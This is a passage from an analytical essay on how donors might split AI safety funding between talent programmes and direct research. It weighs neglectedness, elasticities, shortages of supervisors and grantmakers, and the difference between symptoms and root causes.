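Talent programmes don't fit this exchange rate well, because a fellowship passes much of its money on to the fellows. With $150 million a year, talent programmes would score about 5.6 by money. If 200 people run them (a guess, for illustration), they would score 7.4 by staff, making them look seven or eight times as neglected. 80,000 Hours tells analysts to use the lower score when the two differ, since that is where most of the resources are, so talent programmes would score about 5.6 despite the shortage of staff.

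In its guide to AI safety fieldbuilding, however, 80,000 Hours calls the work badly neglected, citing evidence about the supply of workers. Leaders of organisations throughout the field told it that fieldbuilding is one of the most impactful things to work on, that many people in direct roles should be doing it instead, and that good fieldbuilders are very hard to hire. They broadly agreed on all three points. For example, thousands of people applied for one round of a three-month fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy organisation, while only a few qualified people applied for a staff job helping with the programme.

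But this compares all the applicants for the fellowship with only the qualified applicants for the job. According to the same guide, some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but typically only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for, so direct work has this problem too. A three-month fellowship also requires less of an applicant than a job does. It would be fairer to compare this vacancy with one for a policy researcher at IAPS, counting only the qualified applicants for both.

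The estimate that 2,000 people will go through research fellowships in 2026 and only 300 through other kinds is also hard to interpret. It is evidence of neglect only if the field needs a more even ratio, and a field presumably needs fewer organisers than researchers, as BlueDot's small staff suggests. If one organiser can support 20 researchers, 2,000 new researchers need 100 organisers. But the 300 presumably include future journalists and others who won't organise anything, so the supply of organisers may be well below 300.

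The leaders' testimony is harder to dismiss because they do the hiring. But some of them presumably run talent programmes, as 80,000 Hours does, and most managers would like more good applicants than they get.

Part of the explanation may be pay and prestige. 80,000 Hours says that the median technical role pays more than the median fieldbuilding role, and that helping to organise a policy fellowship sounds less impressive at a party than studying the leading AI models. If higher salaries would bring in good applicants, a donor can fix the shortage with money. If they wouldn't, the shortage is a reason not to donate, since an extra million might sit in the bank while the programme looked for staff. It could still be an excellent reason for a capable person to apply, and the guide is, after all, career advice. (Whether money or people are scarcer at present is a further question.)

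### An extra million for either budget

Suppose donors to a field spend $150 million a year on talent programmes and $850 million on direct work. These simplified figures are close to what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave in 2025 and to the total AI grants that lukeprog expected from Good Ventures in 2026.

An extra $1 million raises the talent budget by 0.67 per cent and the direct-work budget by 0.12 per cent. What these increases achieve depends on the two elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage rise in output from a one per cent rise in an input, and the output here is the amount by which the whole field reduces the risk. (Tractability in the formula measures progress as a share of the whole problem, and an elasticity measures it as a share of what the field already achieves. Converting one into the other multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same number,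 so it doesn't affect the result.)

If *a* is the elasticity for talent programmes and *b* is the elasticity for direct work, the extra million raises the field's output by 0.67 × *a* per cent if it goes to talent and by 0.12 × *b* per cent if it goes to direct work. Talent is the better use of the million if *a* ÷ *b* is greater than 150 ÷ 850, or about 0.18. The table shows some results if *b* is 0.4, which is also an invented figure.

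| Elasticity for talent programmes | Rise in output from $1 million for talent | Rise in output from $1 million for direct work | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.013% | 0.047% | Direct work |
| 0.05 | 0.033% | 0.047% | Direct work |
| 0.07 | 0.047% | 0.047% | About equal |
| 0.10 | 0.067% | 0.047% | Talent |
| 0.20 | 0.133% | 0.047% | Talent |

With a threshold ratio of 0.18, talent programmes can be less than a fifth as elastic as direct work and still be the better buy. But programmes with a small budget tend to have a small elasticity too. Suppose only a tenth of researchers are in the field because of a talent programme. If the next places are no better than the average so far, 1 per cent more money for the programmes brings in at most 0.1 per cent more researchers. If 1 per cent more researchers raises output by 0.5 per cent, *a* is at most 0.05, and direct work is the better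 buy. With these figures, talent programmes are the better buy only if they are responsible for more than about 14 per cent of the researchers. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many researchers would have entered the field without the programmes.

Cotton-Barratt's model gives some idea of how far wrong a guess about tractability might be. It covers research on a problem of unknown difficulty, and his simplest version values an extra dollar at

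*p* × *B* ÷ (*R* × ln *m*)

where *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success by the time the field has spent *m* times as much as it has so far. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt tried a benefit of $1,000 billion, spending of $5 billion, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time spending reached a hundred times the present total. The result was $22 of benefit per dollar. Replacing the hundred with ten gives $43, and replacing it with a thousand gives $14. A hundredfold disagreement about the difficulty thus changes the answer only threefold, because of the logarithm.

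Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness, and that if a problem might plausibly be easy, uncertainty about its tractability will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of about ten. An error of that size matters little when one problem receives a thousand times as much money as another. Here scale is equal, and the direct-work budget is only 5.7 times the talent budget. On 80,000 Hours' scale this is a difference of 1.5 points, and 80,000 Hours regards anything up to 3 as more like a close call. An error about tractability well within Cotton-Barratt's range could therefore reverse the result.

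The same reasoning gives a rule for the whole budget. At the best split, nobody can do more good by moving a dollar from one side to the other. Wiebe compares this to the standard problem in microeconomics of a consumer with a fixed budget, who spends until the last dollar on each good is worth the same. The next talent dollar raises output in proportion to *a* divided by the talent budget, and the next direct-work dollar in proportion to *b* divided by the direct-work budget. Setting these equal gives:

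talent budget ÷ direct-work budget = *a* ÷ *b*

The budgets for talent programmes and direct work should be proportional to their elasticities. If talent programmes are a quarter as elastic as direct work, a field with $1 billion should spend $200 million on talent and $800 million on direct work. If they are half as elastic, it should spend $333 million on talent and $667 million on direct work.

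Small departures from the rule reduce the field's output only slightly. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4, moving from the present $150 million to the ideal $200 million would raise output by less than half a per cent. If *a* is 0.2, the ideal is $333 million, and moving to it would raise output by about 6 per cent.

These calculations assume that the elasticities stay the same as money moves. If they don't, the rule still describes the best split, but a donor can't find it from today's elasticities. Constant elasticities also imply that a field with no talent programmes would achieve nothing, which is false because some people would come anyway. The rule also assumes that a donor can tell the two budgets apart, which is difficult with a grant to Redwood. Finally, it assumes that both elasticities measure risk reduction over the same period, though a talent grant takes longer to reduce risk.

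The budgets must also be complete. If AI companies spend another $850 million a year on safety, the threshold falls from 0.18 to 0.09, and new donors would change it again. Universities train most of the people whom talent programmes recruit, but the $150 million includes hardly any of the money spent on that training. 80,000 Hours excludes such indirect effort from neglectedness and instead lowers the problem's tractability score. A donor who does the same should lower the estimate of *a*.

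Finally, other funders have to stick to their plans. Cotton-Barratt also assumes this, and thinks it is likely to hold in the very short term. Over longer periods, a grant might attract money from others or drive it away.

### When a small budget is misleading

In *Against neglectedness*, Arepo (2017) complained that effective altruists prized neglectedness with very little justification. How much weight neglectedness deserves depends partly on how quickly returns diminish.

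Cotton-Barratt argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that returns to a field tend to be roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources for science grow exponentially. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, which is how neglectedness enters the formula.

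Funders don't always assume such a steep decline. ABlank (2024), in *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, notes that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but used a gentler curve for GiveWell's returns. Doubling the budget reduces the value of the next dollar by 23 per cent on that curve, compared with 50 per cent under logarithmic returns. The table shows how much a small budget is worth under each assumption, if talent programmes and direct work otherwise had identical returns.

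| Shape of returns | Value of the next dollar at $150 million, compared with $850 million |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 5.7 times as much |
| Square root | 2.4 times as much |
| Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell | 1.9 times as much |
| Linear | The same |

The square root is there because the logarithmic law may not hold for a young field. Cotton-Barratt mentions a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number in mature fields and with its square root in new ones. If AI safety is like those new fields, quadrupling the number of people in it would only double the number of first-rate ones. Cotton-Barratt also expects the logarithmic law to apply where a field's problems are one-off and not too similar to each other. Adding places to a fellowship mostly repeats the same work for more people, so there is less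 reason to expect its returns to be logarithmic.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", the progress from the next dollar divided by the average progress per dollar over the whole job. Leverage is high while there is still easy work to do, even if people have already spent a lot. With linear returns, it is always one. A donor who could estimate leverage would not need to use low existing spending on a problem as a proxy for it.

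Returns may not diminish smoothly. Imagine a new fellowship that needs $2 million for staff, premises and a curriculum before it can admit anyone, and then $50,000 for each place. A lone donor giving $1 million would fund no places, while one giving $4 million would fund 40. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more likely within an organisation than across a whole problem area, so a donor funding a single organisation may still face them.

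Saulius Šimčikas used to think it an advantage that almost nobody was working on baitfish, fish stocking or the rodents fed to pet snakes. In *A cause can be too neglected* (Šimčikas, 2020), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2020, he explains why he came to see it as a disadvantage too. He argues that work on a new cause is harder to start because there is no body of knowledge to draw on, everyone at the new organisation is a beginner, and supporters have to care about a problem they have never heard of. A donor who wants to fund a suicide hotline, by contrast, can give to people who already know how to run one.

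One reader of *A cause can be too neglected* asked whether low tractability already accounts for this. Šimčikas agreed that the formula is true by definition, except for a completely new cause, where any gift is an infinite percentage increase. He worried about people who use the criteria casually and treat an empty field as a good sign. Another reader suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a given size, since a large grant can cover set-up costs that a small one may not.

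Most research fellowships in AI safety are past the set-up stage, so a donor can pay for more places at an existing one. 80,000 Hours says that few programmes train the people who run talent programmes, and that there is no single route into the work. Such training may be the most neglected kind of talent programme, but a donor would probably have to pay more of the set-up costs. Šimčikas called his own argument minor and said that the value of learning about a new cause could outweigh it.

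A budget may also be small because funders have looked and found little worth paying for. sbehmer (2018), in *Is Neglectedness a Strong Predictor of Marginal Impact?*, accepts that if other people spread their money at random, diminishing returns would make neglected causes promising. But most funders put at least some thought into where their money goes. If Coefficient Giving had moved money between talent programmes and direct work until the last dollar did equal good in each, a split of 150 to 850 would mean that talent programmes were 0.18 times as elastic as direct work, and an outside donor would have no reason to favour either. Coefficient Giving is unlikely to have balanced the two so exactly, since separate teams make the grants and staff time limits how much they can give.

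80,000 Hours says that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect a problem for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people it affects. Indifference to future generations may well explain why the world spends so little on existential risk. It doesn't explain why funders who do care about existential risk would put 15 per cent of their money into talent programmes when they should put in 30. They would need some other bad reason, perhaps that a laboratory can show them papers within a year, while a fellowship's effect on careers takes longer to appear. Before relying on such a reason, a donor could ask Coefficient Giving which talent programmes it has recently turned down, and why.

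## Whether money or people are scarcer

Suppose a laboratory that pays its researchers $200,000 a year can choose between $200,000 in cash and another capable researcher whose first year's salary is already covered. If equally good candidates are available, the two offers are worth about the same, because the laboratory can use the cash to hire one of them. If it can't find anyone good enough, the researcher is worth more. The cash is worth more if the laboratory has all the researchers it can use and is short of something else, such as computing time.

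A field is talent-constrained if another capable person would add more than the money that person costs, and funding-constrained if the money would add more. Benjamin Todd proposed a similar definition in 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. His definition covers one kind of talent at a time, so a field can be short of managers while having more graduates than it can employ. 80,000 Hours added a note to the article in 2019 saying that the term had caused confusion and that naming the specific skills a problem lacks is much more useful.

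The binding constraint is the input that would raise output most if increased now. As soon as it is relieved, another input can become the binding constraint. Absorption is a field's ability to give newcomers useful jobs and supervision. If absorption is poor, every employer may report a shortage of people and still be unable to make use of another graduate.

### Why higher pay may not end a shortage

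An employer with money and no suitable applicants can offer higher pay. This often works for a single employer, but it can cost far more than the new salary. Say a laboratory has ten researchers on $200,000 and an eleventh wants $250,000. If the laboratory then has to match that salary for the other ten, the new hire costs $750,000 a year, which is her own salary plus ten raises of $50,000.

Higher pay may only move people around within the field. If there are 100 experienced AI safety researchers in the world, one laboratory can outbid another for them, but the total stays at 100. Good pay attracts more people eventually, but Todd pointed out that the skills take years to acquire. He also doubted that money could buy this work from people who don't care about it. He imagined a donor paying ordinary computer scientists to study the risks of AI. The donor would struggle to tell whether they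 were working on anything that mattered, because the questions are vague and progress is hard to judge from day to day.

Economists would call money and labour imperfect substitutes. Different kinds of labour also complement each other, so a field can have too many researchers of one kind and too few of another.

In a hypothetical field of 100 senior researchers and 400 juniors, each senior can supervise three juniors, and a junior without a supervisor produces nothing useful.

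| Change | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 400 | 300 |
| 50 more juniors arrive | 100 | 450 | 300 |
| 10 more seniors arrive | 110 | 400 | 330 |
| 25 juniors become seniors | 125 | 375 | 375 |

Another junior adds nothing because 100 are already idle, while each new senior does her own research and puts three of them to work. The first 33 new seniors occupy 99 juniors, leaving one for the 34th. After that, juniors are in short supply, and a fellowship for beginners becomes cost-effective again.

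The example leaves out a few things. If employers pick the best 300 juniors, a newcomer who is better than the weakest of them takes that person's place, and the field gains the difference. Most future seniors will also come from today's juniors, so an extra junior's value is zero only for this year. Salaries matter too. At $200,000 each, a new senior and her three juniors cost $800,000 a year, and training her achieves nothing if nobody will pay that.

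### The argument from 2015 to 2023

In 2015 Todd thought that effective altruists paid too much attention to where money was short. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million to AI safety through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other rich donors who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few. He expected donations to grow much faster over the next two to five years than the number of people ready to do the work, making people scarcer relative to money.

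In July 2023 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on a grant, reported the opposite in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For years grantmakers had told him they could fund everything promising and have money left over. Within a month or two that had reversed, although he knew this mostly by word of mouth. He suspected that researchers might be moving into the field a little faster than funders, but he didn't know whether the shortage would last.

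Funding figures supported him. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023), a report on its recent grants, the fund was spending about $1 million a month and had just under $1 million in reserve at the start of July. It had also raised its bar so that 28 per cent of its earlier 2022 grants would have missed it. By September one of its managers expected it to fall short by $450,000 a month over the next six months, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. One reader of Wentworth's post blamed FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had drawn many people into the field before it collapsed.

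Other readers doubted that money was the main limit. One had asked staff at Open Philanthropy, who said they had too few qualified grantmakers to hand the money out fast enough. Another compared funders and found that in 2022 Open Philanthropy had made 53 AI safety grants worth over $70 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund had made 135 worth about $5 million. The two accounts are compatible, because an individual who needed $19,000, the smaller fund's median grant, could be short of money while the biggest funder was short of staff.

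Someone from FAR, a safety research organisation, wrote that FAR would still rather hire a person above its bar than have that person earn money elsewhere and donate it, but that "the math is getting a lot closer". News of the change spread poorly. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a would-be researcher describes spending about six months asking people whether to donate or do research, without anyone mentioning that the field was short of money.

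### What employers said in 2025

The best recent evidence about employers comes from the MATS fellowship, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at companies, non-profits, think tanks, government bodies and funders, mostly on the technical side, so his findings about governance come from fewer conversations. He reports impressions and gives no counts.

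Teichman found many talented juniors and too few people able to supervise them. Even where there was money, a senior researcher could supervise only so many juniors well. Organisations therefore looked for people who could work almost unsupervised from the start, and preferred candidates whom a trusted colleague had worked with. Some large organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of their own headcount rules.

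The interviewees thought AI was making this worse. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from AI systems, while juniors tend to accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. These forecasts may soon be out of date, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its previous round held up.

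That earlier round, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), drew on 31 interviews. It sorted people into Iterators, who run experiments quickly on an established agenda; Connectors, who create new agendas; and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. The big AI companies then wanted experienced Iterators to clear a backlog of experiments, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff also prioritised Amplifiers. In 2025 employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more daily experimental work.

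MATS has a stake in this because it trains people for these employers. But a fellowship for new researchers gains little by saying that the field can't absorb them, which makes the finding more believable.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of publications on hiring from roughly the previous three years, reached the same view of technical research. It adds that research managers are particularly hard to find and that they needn't be great researchers. The review relies heavily on material from MATS, so it is only partly independent confirmation. Its author, who had spent about four months in the field before gathering the sources in late April 2026, acknowledges both this reliance and their short experience.

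The review's other findings vary in strength:

- **Information security:** nearly half of the posts at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for security skills, and very few talent programmes teach them.
- **Operations:** senior people are scarce, and without a head of operations an organisation may be unable to grow at all.
- **Policy:** the best public source on what employers want dates from 2023. Newer, unpublished information suggests a need for experienced political operators and for people who understand both policy and the technology.
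- **Founders and leaders:** the author suspects a shortage but found no solid evidence of one.

There is also evidence of a surplus of juniors. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* describes people who have the skills and want to work but can't find a position, and calls this a failure of the job market.

### Two thousand researchers and three hundred others

The 2026 estimate of about 2,000 research fellows and 300 other fellows comes from *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, by Topaz, agucova and Bates. They count around 20 research fellowships and about seven others. They use "generalists" to mean programme managers, fieldbuilders, founders, chiefs of staff and similar people. They guess that existing programmes lead to only five or ten generalists being hired for fieldbuilding each year.

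This mix may affect who ends up in every other job. Newcomers usually meet employers and show commitment through a fellowship, and most fellowships select for research ability. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many of them admit fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. They will probably turn down someone who would be an excellent manager but is only a fairly good researcher. Those who get in have good reason to stay in research, where the steps from one job to the next are clearer. When an organisation later needs a director, it often chooses a former researcher, because researchers are the people it knows.

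Topaz and colleagues conclude that AI safety is limited mainly by a shortage of generalists. After speaking to about 30 senior leaders over six months, they report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract five or fewer, even when hundreds apply. "Qualified" includes a strong commitment to the mission and good knowledge of AI safety, so these counts depend on how much of each an employer demands.

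The ratio of fellowship places adds little support for this claim, because it roughly matches the mix of people already employed. The same writers estimate that a few thousand people do research in AI safety and a few hundred do the other work. The hiring evidence supports the claim better, but it comes from people with a stake in the answer. Their organisations, Kairos and Constellation, run the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists that was announced in the same post.

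### The case for more grantmakers

Coefficient Giving's staff think the shortage of grantmakers is especially serious. Julian Hazell, who used to make grants there, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. In May 2026 lukeprog wrote that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

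Hiring her is then worth as much as spending the money a year sooner. If a year's delay wastes a tenth of the money's value (an invented figure), she adds about $3 million. That is a tenth of the headline number but still many times her salary. She may add more by improving the grants or finding projects that nobody else would have found.

Readers were sceptical. Marcus Abramovitch, the commenter who estimated that the field had about 1,400 people, divided that by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers for each. He thought one grantmaker could handle more than that, since many grants are renewals and many go to organisations with several staff. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that Abramovitch should have counted the people who could be working in the field if they were funded, and that some of the work, such as designing an organisation and finding a founder for it, takes far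 more time than judging applications. Abramovitch answered that if good projects are scarcer than money, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead.

Aaron Scher, another reader, set out when it makes sense to hire more of them.

| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Many strong applicants** | Grantmakers matter for choosing between applicants, but a few may be enough | Existing grantmakers could fund more freely, though more staff might prevent harmful grants |
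| **Few strong applicants** | Grantmakers should do direct work or raise money | More grantmakers help only if they can create good projects |

Scher thinks the field is in the bottom right-hand corner. If so, everything depends on whether grantmakers can create good projects, and he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that they can. lukeprog reports strong success so far, including some large new organisations whose founders came from outside the staff's networks, but he gives no figures. Scher expected creating projects to be very hard and wondered whether ordinary talent programmes might be a better use of the money.

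The hiring round also raised doubts. Coefficient Giving extended the deadline because it had too few applications. In June a rejected applicant posted an email in which the funder said more than 1,500 people had applied. (The round covered other catastrophic risks as well as AI.) Someone had already asked why the funder didn't hire the runner-up when its first choice said no. lukeprog replied that it sometimes does, but that it won't hire anyone below its bar, partly because managers' time is scarce too. He added that recent graduates have done well as grantmakers, but the funder can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

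Like the laboratories, the funder has money and plenty of applicants but too few people to supervise the applicants who need it. Its staff were already describing a shortage of grantmakers in 2023. Rapid growth may explain some of the shortage. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in a year, and the grantmaking staff at Longview Philanthropy, another funder, grew from four to ten. Teams growing this fast may not be able to grow much faster without hiring weaker candidates, whatever donors offer to pay.

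### Measuring a shortage

Todd suggested asking leaders how much money they would trade for a hire. 80,000 Hours tried this with four professors of biomedical research, asking how much annual funding they would give up for an "especially good researcher". The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two were in the millions. Four answers that differ at least tenfold are too few to support a firm conclusion. The question was also about an exceptional researcher, so a donor can infer little from the answers about the value of hiring another ordinary researcher.

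The sum an employer names for a hire depends partly on how much money the employer already has. A laboratory with $50 million it can't spend will name a huge sum for any decent hire, because another dollar is worth so little to it, while a laboratory with no reserves will name a small sum for the same person. The sum also reflects the hire's value to that employer rather than to the field. If she comes from another safety laboratory, the field gains only the difference between what she does in the new job and what she did in the old one. Even with a good estimate of a hire's value, a donor still needs to know what it costs to produce one. If a hire is worth $1 million and a fellowship spends $2 million for each extra one, the donor should not fund the fellowship.

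Vacancy counts can overstate a shortage of people, though they seem more objective, because a vacancy can mean growth. In its job advertisement *Recruiting Lead*, MATS says the fellowship aims to double in size by filling more than 40 full-time posts within a year. A count taken at the start would include all of these posts, even if every one were easy to fill. Counts can also understate a shortage. In the invented field with 100 seniors, employers would advertise no posts for the idle juniors, since nobody could supervise them. And if an organisation can't replace its director, a researcher may take over out of duty, which makes the post look filled.

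A third measure is the gap between the first and second candidates. If the runner-up is nearly as good, the employer loses little when its first choice goes elsewhere. lukeprog's claim that a refusal often means one grantmaker fewer implies that the gap is very large. But employers judge the gap from ratings, and even the best assessments predict performance only moderately well. If the correlation between ratings and later performance is 0.5, a candidate rated one standard deviation above the runner-up can be expected to perform only half a standard deviation better. Employers who take the ratings at face value will see twice the gap they should expect.

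A big gap also doesn't mean that more applicants would help much. Suppose 1,500 people apply for one post, and the best of them would do $1 million more good a year than the second best. One more applicant from the same pool has a 1 in 1,501 chance of being the best, so she adds about $670 a year on average. If the employer would hire everyone above its bar, an extra applicant adds the full value of a filled post if she clears the bar and nothing otherwise. The value of a talent programme in a field like this therefore depends much more on how many people it lifts over the bar than on how many it trains.

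### Which barriers look worth removing now

On the evidence up to mid-2026, funding more entry-level places in technical research looks like the weakest option. Supervisors are scarce, employers expect to want fewer junior staff, and many fellowships already accept fewer people than they have room for, so extra places might go unfilled. The same goes for general publicity aimed at students who would apply for those places. There is still a case for funding programmes that can find exceptional people or persuade mentors to supervise when they otherwise wouldn't.

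Funding the creation of more supervisors looks much better. A donor could pay for experienced managers from other fields to learn enough about AI safety to run research teams, since a research manager needn't be a leading researcher. Making juniors easier to judge would also help. Teichman's interviewees wanted mentors to write structured evaluations of each fellow's judgement, speed and independence, which would cost very little. Some also wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research.

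Programmes for senior operations staff and other generalists also deserve funding, but only in small grants that test whether they work. Almost all the evidence for this shortage comes from people who hire or train generalists, and a few cohorts would show whether employers hire the graduates. Current vacancies are a good reason to fund security training, though AI may soon change what security staff do. In policy, the interview evidence supports placements inside legislatures and agencies over stand-alone projects. A donor can pay for a placement in Washington or Brussels, but can't do much about the citizenship or clearance that some government jobs require.

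Where grantmaking is short of people, a donor may be able to do some of the work personally. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes on people who know the field to assess grants for a month or two, and a donor with similar knowledge could investigate small projects that Coefficient Giving has no time to look at. Some of those projects will be direct work. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Coefficient Giving also avoids whole groups of projects because of limits on its position. A good team in those areas may still lack only money.

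## Symptoms and causes of a talent shortage

A donor who pays to turn experienced managers into research supervisors may find the field short of supervisors again five years later, perhaps because AI companies have hired half of them at salaries non-profits couldn't match. Some critics would expect this of talent programmes in general. On their view, a shortage of capable people has a deeper cause: too few posts, weak institutions in the field, pay set by AI companies, immigration law that keeps people out, or too little public worry to make governments act. A talent programme, they would say, treats only the symptom, so the shortage returns when the grant ends.

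The objection may well be right about some programmes, but it relies on a distinction between "symptom" and "root cause" that is harder to apply to a shortage of people than it seems.

### What makes something a cause

The philosopher James Woodward explains causes as things one could, at least in principle, use to change their effects. On the account he defends in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation and Manipulability*, X causes Y if Y would change under an intervention on X, meaning a change to X that affects Y only through X and leaves Y's other causes alone. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand won't bring on a storm, so the reading isn't a cause of it.

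The proviso about other routes rules out cases like the placebo effect, where patients recover because they took a pill, though the drug in it does nothing. A talent programme could work in a similar way. Suppose a funder announces a huge training scheme, and the announcement convinces employers that the field will keep growing, so they create more posts. More people find work, but not because of the training, so another donor who copied the training without the publicity would achieve nothing.

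With this account, the three terms can have fairly exact meanings. A symptom of a condition is an effect that somebody could change without changing the condition. A proximate cause of an outcome affects it with nothing else in between. A root cause is the point where the chain of causes begins. Here is an invented chain:

AI companies offer high pay → experienced researchers leave non-profits → juniors lack supervisors → non-profits finish less research

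The lack of supervisors is a symptom of the high pay companies offer, and training a few more supervisors would hardly change that pay. But it is also a cause of the unfinished research. More supervisors would mean more finished projects, so the shortage is worth reducing even if the pay stays high.

Whether a cause counts as proximate, or direct, depends on which variables the analyst includes. Woodward calls X a direct cause of Y if changing X changes Y while every other variable in the system of interest stays fixed. If someone adds "hours of supervision per junior" to the chain, the lack of supervisors is then a proximate cause only of how many hours each junior gets.

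The other end of the chain has the same problem. The companies pay so much partly because investors expect enormous profits, and investors expect them partly because governments have put few limits on the industry. Non-profits can't match the pay because donors give too little, and that may be because too few people worry about AI. An economist might call the investors' expectations the root cause, while a campaigner might choose the lack of regulation. Both could be right about every link and differ only about where to stop.

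Woodward's account also allows for a cause with no net effect. Extra fellowship places add trained researchers and also take up mentors' time. Both effects on research are real, but they could cancel out. A donor needs to know the net effect, and calling the programme deep or shallow doesn't help determine it.

### Refilling a leaking pool

Each side can accuse the other of treating symptoms. Supporters of talent programmes can point out that a laboratory may fix a dangerous flaw in one AI model and then find another in the next, because too few people know how to build safe models. Supporters of direct work can reply that a talent programme only replaces the people who leave the field and does not address why they leave.

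Suppose that each year 200 people join a field and a fifth of its members leave. The field settles at 1,000 people, because 200 then leave each year. If a programme brings in another 50 a year, the field eventually grows to 1,250. If the programme then closes, the extra 250 fall to about 82 after five years and 27 after ten.

Cutting the share who leave from 20 to 16 per cent would also bring the field to 1,250. But this gain would be no more lasting if people stayed because a donor topped up their salaries. They would start leaving at the old rate when the money stopped, and the extra 250 would dwindle as before.

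So the choice between retaining people and recruiting new ones depends mainly on cost. With 1,250 people, the lower rate of leaving keeps about 50 people a year who would otherwise go. A donor who can't tell which 50 they are may have to pay everyone. At $20,000 each, that is $25 million a year, or $500,000 for each departure prevented. Recruiting 50 new people might well be cheaper, if they are as good as the ones who leave. But a better manager might persuade people to stay at almost no cost, in which case retention would clearly be worth funding.

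### Three questions to ask instead

Rather than decide what is a symptom, a donor can ask three questions about any proposed remedy:

1. Does the effect last after the funding stops?
2. Does the deeper cause respond to money?
3. What does each unit of lasting effect cost?

To answer the last question, the donor needs a unit that works for both temporary and permanent remedies, such as a year of supervision. By that measure, a grant that provides one supervisor for ten years counts the same as one that provides ten supervisors for a year, ignoring when the supervision happens.

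Suppose a field is about to lose 20 supervisors to AI companies. A donor could keep them by topping up their salaries by $100,000 a year each. This would buy 20 supervisor-years for every $2 million, and nothing after the payments end. Alternatively, the donor could spend $500,000 once on a campaign for a law requiring AI companies to lend 20 experienced safety researchers to outside organisations at the companies' expense. If passed, the law would provide 20 supervisor-years annually for as long as it lasted.

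The table shows what the campaign would cost per expected year of supervision, depending on how much it might raise the law's chance of passing.

| Rise in the chance of passing | Law lasts 2 years | Law lasts 10 years | Law lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $1,250,000 | $250,000 | $83,000 |
| 5 percentage points | $250,000 | $50,000 | $17,000 |
| 20 percentage points | $63,000 | $13,000 | $4,000 |

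The top-ups cost $100,000 per year of supervision in every case. If the law would last ten years and the $500,000 campaign raises its chances by one percentage point, the campaign produces an expected two years of supervision, while the same money spent on top-ups would produce five. The top-ups are then the better buy, even though the donor has to fund them every year and they don't address the deeper cause. If the campaign raises the chances by five points, it produces an expected ten years of supervision and is the better buy.

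The first column shows how much the campaign raises the law's chance of passing, so a law with a 60 per cent chance with or without the campaign counts as zero. The donor should also count only the years by which the campaign brings the law forward. If the law would have passed five years later anyway, a five-point rise in its chance of passing costs $100,000 per year of supervision, the same as the top-ups.

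Nobody knows these chances to within a few points, and the companies would lobby against the law. The donor can be much more confident about the top-ups. That difference in confidence would matter only if the campaign were narrowly ahead. With a rise of 20 points and a law that lasts 30 years, the campaign is about 24 times as cost-effective, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the decision.

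Addressing a deeper cause can still count as removing a talent barrier rather than as direct work. The law in the example removes a talent barrier because its purpose is to supply supervisors. Campaigning for a law that required independent safety tests would be direct work, because that law would aim to lower the risk itself, even though it would also create jobs for testers.

### The constraint that binds

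Development economists have had a similar argument about how to make poor countries grow. In the decade or so before 2005, many governments carried out long lists of recommended reforms, with disappointing results in some countries. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) argued that a government should first find the most binding constraint on growth and work on that.

They considered several other strategies. Removing every distortion in the economy at once would work in theory, but no government can do it, or even list them all. Carrying out whatever reforms are feasible may do harm, because removing one distortion can make another worse. A government could try to predict these interactions, but economists aren't good at predicting them. Starting with the biggest distortion may not work either. A country may have very high taxes on borrowing from abroad, but if its firms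 have nothing they want to invest in, removing those taxes will hardly affect growth.

The recommended strategy uses a quantity they call λ, which is the gain in welfare from slightly reducing a distortion, ignoring any effects on the others. The full gain is then:

gain from easing one constraint = λ + effects through the other distortions

Since the last term is so hard to predict, they advise choosing reforms where λ is probably large, so that bad side effects are less likely to cancel the gain. They first find which proximate determinant of growth, such as saving, investment or education, is holding growth back, and then look for the distortions behind it, which is nearly the opposite of looking for the root cause first.

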